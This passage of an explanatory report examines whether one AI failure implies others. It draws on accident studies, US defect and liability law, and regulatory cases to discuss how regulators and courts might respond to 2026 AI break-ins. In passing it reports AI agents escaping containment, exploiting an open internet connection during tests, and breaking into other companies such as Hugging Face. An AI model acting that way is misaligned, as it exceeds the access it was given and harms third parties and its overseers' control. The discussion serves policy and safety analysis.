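The company's own investigation found, among other things, that the chemical lines were clearly labelled outside the machine but not inside, where the maintenance took place. The company quickly corrected this. Cook and Woods, who were outside consultants, found broader problems. The rules required two workers so that one could watch the other for mistakes, but some steps were so complicated that one had to read instructions from a screen while the other carried them out. Other steps put them on opposite sides of the machine, where neither could see what the other was doing.

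The company took safety seriously and had an excellent record, which may have made the hazard harder to see. Fires with this chemical had become so rare that many operators had never experienced one. Managers also wanted quick answers, which encouraged narrow investigations. One recommendation after the second fire was to circulate accident reports faster, but that would not have helped staff who already knew about the first fire and had dismissed it.

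This is one case from one company, and the consultants studied it after the second fire, when the importance of the first was obvious. Nobody knows how many other distant accidents the staff dismissed without any bad result. Some of the differences the staff listed were real, but a difference is reassuring only if it would have prevented the accident or limited the harm. A better fire suppression system might limit the damage, but it would not help a worker identify which line inside the machine held the chemical.

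Woods and colleagues observe that every event is unique at one level of analysis and part of a pattern at another. On that basis alone, a critic could link any two accidents and a company could call the same two unrelated. It is more useful to compare accidents at the level where the cause operates. An AI lab that reads about a rival's break-in can truthfully say that it uses a different model and a different testing contractor, but it still needs to ask whether either difference would have stopped an agent that had found an open internet connection.

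Surfing Complexity suggests that readers of AI incident reports treat the thought that the people involved "should have known" better as a warning sign. Those people may have taken the risk without realizing it, and the reader may be taking the same risk.

People may learn both too much and too little from one AI failure because they tend to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group. Longoni and colleagues asked 300 people to rate how far various agents belonged to the same group as they did, and algorithms averaged 1.86 out of 7, while humans averaged 5.34. Staff at a lab know how their work differs from a rival's, so they may blame only the rival for a failure that people outside the field blame on all AI.

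### How an experiment could detect bias

To tell bias from sound inference, an experiment must compare people's judgements with a right answer. Researchers could give many real AI systems and many people the same tasks and record every failure. They could then tell participants that one system had failed at a task and ask how likely a second system was to fail too.

Suppose AI systems and people both fail 10% of tasks overall. When one AI system fails a task, a second also fails it 40% of the time. When one person fails a task, a second person also fails it 15% of the time. A participant who sees one failure and raises their estimate from 10% to 40% for AI and to 15% for people treats the two groups very differently, but is right about both. Someone who raises the AI estimate to 70% is generalizing too much, and someone who raises it only to 15% is generalizing too little. The experiments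 so far would have shown that the first two participants react more strongly to AI, but not which of the three was right.

Participants would have to give an estimate both before and after hearing about the failure. Otherwise, a low opinion of AI they already held could look like spillover. Researchers should also ask at the start how similar participants think the systems are. A participant who wrongly believes that every AI product runs on the same software may reason well from that belief, and accurate information should help. It is less likely to help someone who already has the facts and still overreacts.

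Another good test would vary the cause, blaming the failure either on a model that two products share or on one customer's database. If participants react equally to both, they are probably paying more attention to the label "AI" than to the explanation. The test would also suit engineers at AI companies, who might instead dismiss the failure in both cases.

Participants also need to know whether the researchers chose the system before or after it failed. The human and AI groups should be equally broad, since "humans in general" covers far more variety than "office assistants".

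For exam questions, half of the data already exists in the published answers of hundreds of models. Sabotage and break-ins would be much harder to study because no comparable record exists for agents or for people.

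## How do regulators and courts decide whether a failure is isolated?

Regulators and judges often have to decide how far a fault extends before anyone has measured how often similar products fail together. American law has several tests for this, which legislators and courts developed for aircraft, cars and ordinary goods. These tests still show fairly well which questions about AI the law can already answer.

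### A bracket, a wheel and a bottle

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order for operators to inspect a product, repair it or limit its use. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), it does so when a product has an unsafe condition that is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". A type design is the approved set of drawings and specifications for a model of aircraft, engine or propeller. A bracket that cracked because it was designed too thin would meet this test, since every aircraft of that type has the same bracket, but a dent that a mechanic made in one wing would not. The rule sets no minimum number of failures, so one cracked bracket can be enough.

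The law on vehicle defects relies more on counting failures. In 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the federal road safety agency about an accident caused by a failed wheel. General Motors (GM) had fitted 810,000 wheels of that type to about 200,000 pickup trucks. GM knew of 53 failures and blamed them on owners overloading their trucks. The government later collected sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures.

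In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". A significant number need not be a large share. The 436 wheel failures in the case came to about 1 wheel in 1,900. The judges wanted to exclude only trivial numbers, and they listed three things to consider: the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how much safety depends on the part.

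Normal operation includes misuse that a maker should expect. GM's lawyer had admitted that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion", so ordinary overloading was no excuse. GM could still defend itself by proving that owners had abused the trucks in ways it could not have foreseen, and the court sent the case back for a trial on that point. A maker can also reduce the group of owners it must warn. If a part fails only in police cars, which get unusually hard use, families with the same part may not need a warning.

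In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the federal trial court in Washington explained that once enough parts have failed, a judge presumes that the whole class has the defect unless the maker proves otherwise. The case was about GM cars whose brakes allegedly locked too early, and GM won. On appeal, in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the broken wheels in an earlier case, which it called "tell-tale, eloquent manifestations of a defect". Any car can skid, so reports of skidding are weaker evidence of a shared defect than broken wheels.

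Under product liability law, a company may have to pay for harm its product caused. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US law that many state courts follow, separates two kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", like one cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. It has a design defect if a "reasonable alternative design" would have made it safer, and then every bottle made to that design has the same defect.

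People who sue over a product's design often want to tell the jury about other accidents. Judges generally allow this only if those accidents were "substantially similar" to the one in the case. They apply the requirement strictly when plaintiffs use the other accidents to prove that the product is dangerous, and more loosely when plaintiffs use them only to prove that the company knew of a risk.

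### The tests applied to AI

No regulator issues airworthiness directives for chatbots, but the reasoning carries over:

| Situation | Aviation test | Vehicle test | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, served as identical copies | Covers every copy | Covers every copy, if failures are significant in number | Covers every copy, probably as a design defect |
| Two products built on one base model | Covers both, if the fault is in the base model | Covers both, if the shared part fails in both | One product's incident counts against the other if the same fault caused both |
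| Two labs with similar testing habits | Does not apply | Does not apply | Weak evidence of a defect, but possible evidence that the second lab knew the risk |

The answer is clearest for identical copies of a system, such as Waymo's cars. US vehicle law already covers the cars and treats their driving software as a part. It requires a maker to act on a safety defect that it finds itself, so Waymo could recall 3,791 cars after one of them encountered a flood, without waiting for a significant number of failures.

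It is harder to decide what to count for a chatbot. The break-in rate in Anthropic's first review, about 1 test run in 23,500, is much lower than GM's 1 wheel in 1,900, but a run lasts minutes or hours and a wheel lasts years. A judge might therefore give more weight to how serious the failures were.

Product liability raises a different problem for identical copies. A model that breaks into other companies has departed from its makers' intentions, like the cracked bottle, but every copy has the same tendency, as with a bad design. The label matters because someone who proves a manufacturing defect need not show that the company could have done better, whereas someone who alleges a design defect usually has to identify a safer alternative. Anthropic's simulations might help with that, since its newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. The injured person would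 still have to show that the safer training was feasible when the company released the older model.

The aviation rules are a useful guide for two products built on one base model. The FAA can issue a directive for an engine that applies to every type of aircraft using it. The directive still applies after an owner modifies the product. If the modification interferes with the required repair, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another method and either show that the change removed the danger or propose a different fix. By the same logic, a bank that had further trained a faulty base model would have to show that the fault was gone.

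Vehicle regulators have traced a defective part across companies too. Takata's airbag inflators, which could explode and spray metal at the driver, led to recalls by 19 carmakers. The defect was in the inflator, so the make of the car mattered little. To trace a faulty AI model in the same way, a regulator would need to know which products use it, but AI companies don't always disclose this.

The aviation and vehicle tests depend on a shared type design or part, so they don't cover a shared habit, such as two labs both leaving test machines online. A court can still deal with a bad habit under negligence law by judging whether someone took reasonable care. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the appeals court still found the owner at fault because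 "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment.

Doctors and lawyers get more protection than ordinary businesses. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that juries in malpractice cases may ask only whether a professional departed from customary practice. The UK's AI Security Institute said that testing with internet access on and safety filters off was common practice, which could be a complete defence for a profession but would be a poor excuse for an ordinary business. Choi argues that strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, suits AI best for now. He would consider the professional standard later, for matters on which experts still disagree.

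US courts are unsure whether product liability covers AI models, and developers argue that it does not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The institute campaigns for laws that would make it apply. From 9 December 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). The EU rules compensate only individuals, so a company such as Hugging Face could not claim under them after a break-in.

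### Where two regulators drew the line

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive for the whole type. It required airlines to give pilots new instructions but let the planes keep flying. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

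A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March, citing evidence from the wreckage and satellite data that the two flights had behaved alike. The grounding covered every US airline that flew the MAX, however good its pilots and mechanics were. Airlines kept flying Airbus aircraft and older 737s, which did not have the software.

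The response to the Boeing 737 MAX itself was narrow, but the failure also led to wider changes in oversight. Investigators found that Boeing had made poor assumptions about how pilots would react and that the FAA had not fully understood the software when it approved the design. In 2020 Congress changed how the FAA certifies all airliners, so Boeing's competitors had to follow new rules after a failure that didn't involve their aircraft.

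California treated a robotaxi crash as one company's failure rather than the whole industry's. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, GM's robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Waymo, a competitor, continued to carry passengers in the same city.

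The department's two main reasons were that Cruise's cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. A company that misleads a regulator provides evidence about its own management but almost none about its rivals. The safety problem is less obviously confined to Cruise, because another company's car might also fail to notice a person trapped underneath it. The department would have needed test results from the other operators to find out, because suspending Cruise could not settle the question.

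A regulator dealing with the AI break-ins of 2026 might have needed to draw lines around a model, a lab and a supplier. A dangerous tendency in one model calls for a response that covers all its users, as the MAX grounding did. Poor monitoring at one lab calls for something closer to the Cruise suspension. Neither response fits the open internet connection in Irregular's tests, because that fault reached several labs through one supplier.

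### Suing one company or making rules for all

Several people in the 2026 debate argued that existing law was enough. *Nvidia CEO Says AI Companies Will Be Sued to Death* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Huang warning labs that if they released something harmful, "it could be civil liabilities, it could be criminal liabilities". *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) reports that Khan, a former head of the US consumer and competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". She thinks prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products.

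Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, agrees that product liability can hold the labs to account, and calls OpenAI's escape "a pedestrian failure of containment". Liability appeals to people who see a failure this way because it makes only the careless company pay, just as a householder sues the plumber who caused the flood.

Lab employees described a cause, competitive pressure, that lawsuits against one company might not address. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, they published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces it with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not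 to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The letter concerns AI research that outruns human control, and the break-ins do not prove its claim about competition. But competitive pressure could also lead labs to rush their testing, which would make it a common cause of incidents at companies with different models and staff. The signers know this pressure firsthand, but they are a small, self-selected group. By one early count, they made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

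Huang rejected the premise. According to Dina, he said nobody was pushing the labs to ship untested products. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made the same point more bluntly: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, which quotes him, also raises the objections that China would not wait and that big labs may welcome rules that keep smaller rivals out.

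Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a well-known puzzle in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose there are two labs, and these are the profits of one of them in billions of dollars:

| This lab's choice | If the other lab is careful | If the other lab rushes |
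|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 8 | 2 |
| Rush | 10 | 5 |

Each lab earns more by rushing, whatever the other lab does. If both rush for this reason, each earns 5 instead of 8. Either lab could stop, as Sinofsky says, but it would lose money by stopping alone, as the letter's signers say.

Liability can change a lab's choice between rushing and being careful. If rushing also brought an average of more than $3 billion in damages, being careful would pay better in both columns. So a shared pressure does not by itself prove that liability is inadequate. But victims have to notice the harm, trace it to a lab and win in court. Most of the victims in Anthropic's July report did not notice it. If rushing caused one serious incident on average and victims won one case in five, the award would have to exceed $15 billion to have the same effect. After a catastrophe, a company could not pay more than it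 owned.

Khan has a different legal answer to the race between labs. She believes the FTC could treat dangerous behavior by AI companies as an unfair method of competition when they know that rivals may feel compelled to follow. Wright explains that she cited a 1934 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, about a company that sold sweets to children in packages with an element of gambling. Competitors had to copy a practice they thought wrong or lose business, and the court held that the FTC could stop it. Khan's approach would directly target the pressure that labs share, though the FTC would first have to show which conduct was dangerous.

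Khan thinks existing law is not enough. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls on Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power. She also says that a pattern of dangerous behaviour by agents raises "very serious questions" about companies that keep developing them the same way. That is close to the rule about what a company knew, since a lab could hardly claim after July 2026 that nobody had warned it.

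The labs' proposals made some critics suspicious. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies want immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own, and a federal block on state laws. Constantin reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability.

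But general rules don't have to replace liability. Under the law in the GM case, a carmaker that met every federal safety standard could still face a lawsuit. Congress could write AI rules the same way.

### Rules before anyone has proved a general fault

The FAA acts when a condition is "likely" to exist in other aircraft. On a precautionary view, a lower probability can be enough if the possible harm is very large. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues similarly. It lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that the sensible course is to slow down, because nobody knows how to ensure that people stay in control of the most capable systems. This argument does not require proof that every lab has the same fault.

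Suppose, using invented figures, that a containment rule would cost each of five labs $40 million a year, or $200 million in total. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the labs share a fault that would cause $6 billion of damage in a year, and that the rule would prevent half of that damage. The rule would save an average of $300 million a year (10% of $3 billion), so it is worth having even though there is a 90% chance that the labs do not share the fault.

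The rule would pay for itself if the chance of a shared fault were above about 7%. If the possible damage were only $600 million, the chance would have to be above 67%. Precaution therefore supports general rules against rare disasters much better than rules against small, common errors. Precaution is also easy to abuse, since anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any rule. A rule that slows useful products also has costs beyond the $200 million.

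The main objection to a rule for all five labs is that it could be unfair as well as expensive. If only one lab had the fault, the other four would spend $160 million to fix a problem they did not have, while a rule for that lab alone would cost $40 million. Small companies would suffer most. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the fixed costs of compliance keep smaller firms out of a market, and that existing laws already cover most harms from AI. A company that had already paid for good containment would also lose part of its advantage over careless rivals.

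Plumbing codes impose the same kind of burden on plumbers who have never flooded a house. Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies are careful, and a company may not know whether it is careful itself. In early July 2026, Anthropic and Google both had clean public records for break-ins.

An industry-wide investigation is less burdensome than a general rule and can show whether a rule is needed. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had described his approach to AI as "we address problems as they arise", according to The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency has nevertheless begun an investigation of the whole industry, and that the attack on Hugging Face made it more urgent. Officials plan to demand documents and testimony from the leading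 developers and the research group METR. Khan doubts that the agency will act independently of the president.

A general rule can also accommodate companies that are already safe. Under the FAA's regulations, anyone may propose another way to address an unsafe condition, and the agency can approve it if it provides an acceptable level of safety. An AI rule could likewise require live monitoring of hacking tests but exempt a lab that proved its test machines had no physical connection to the internet.
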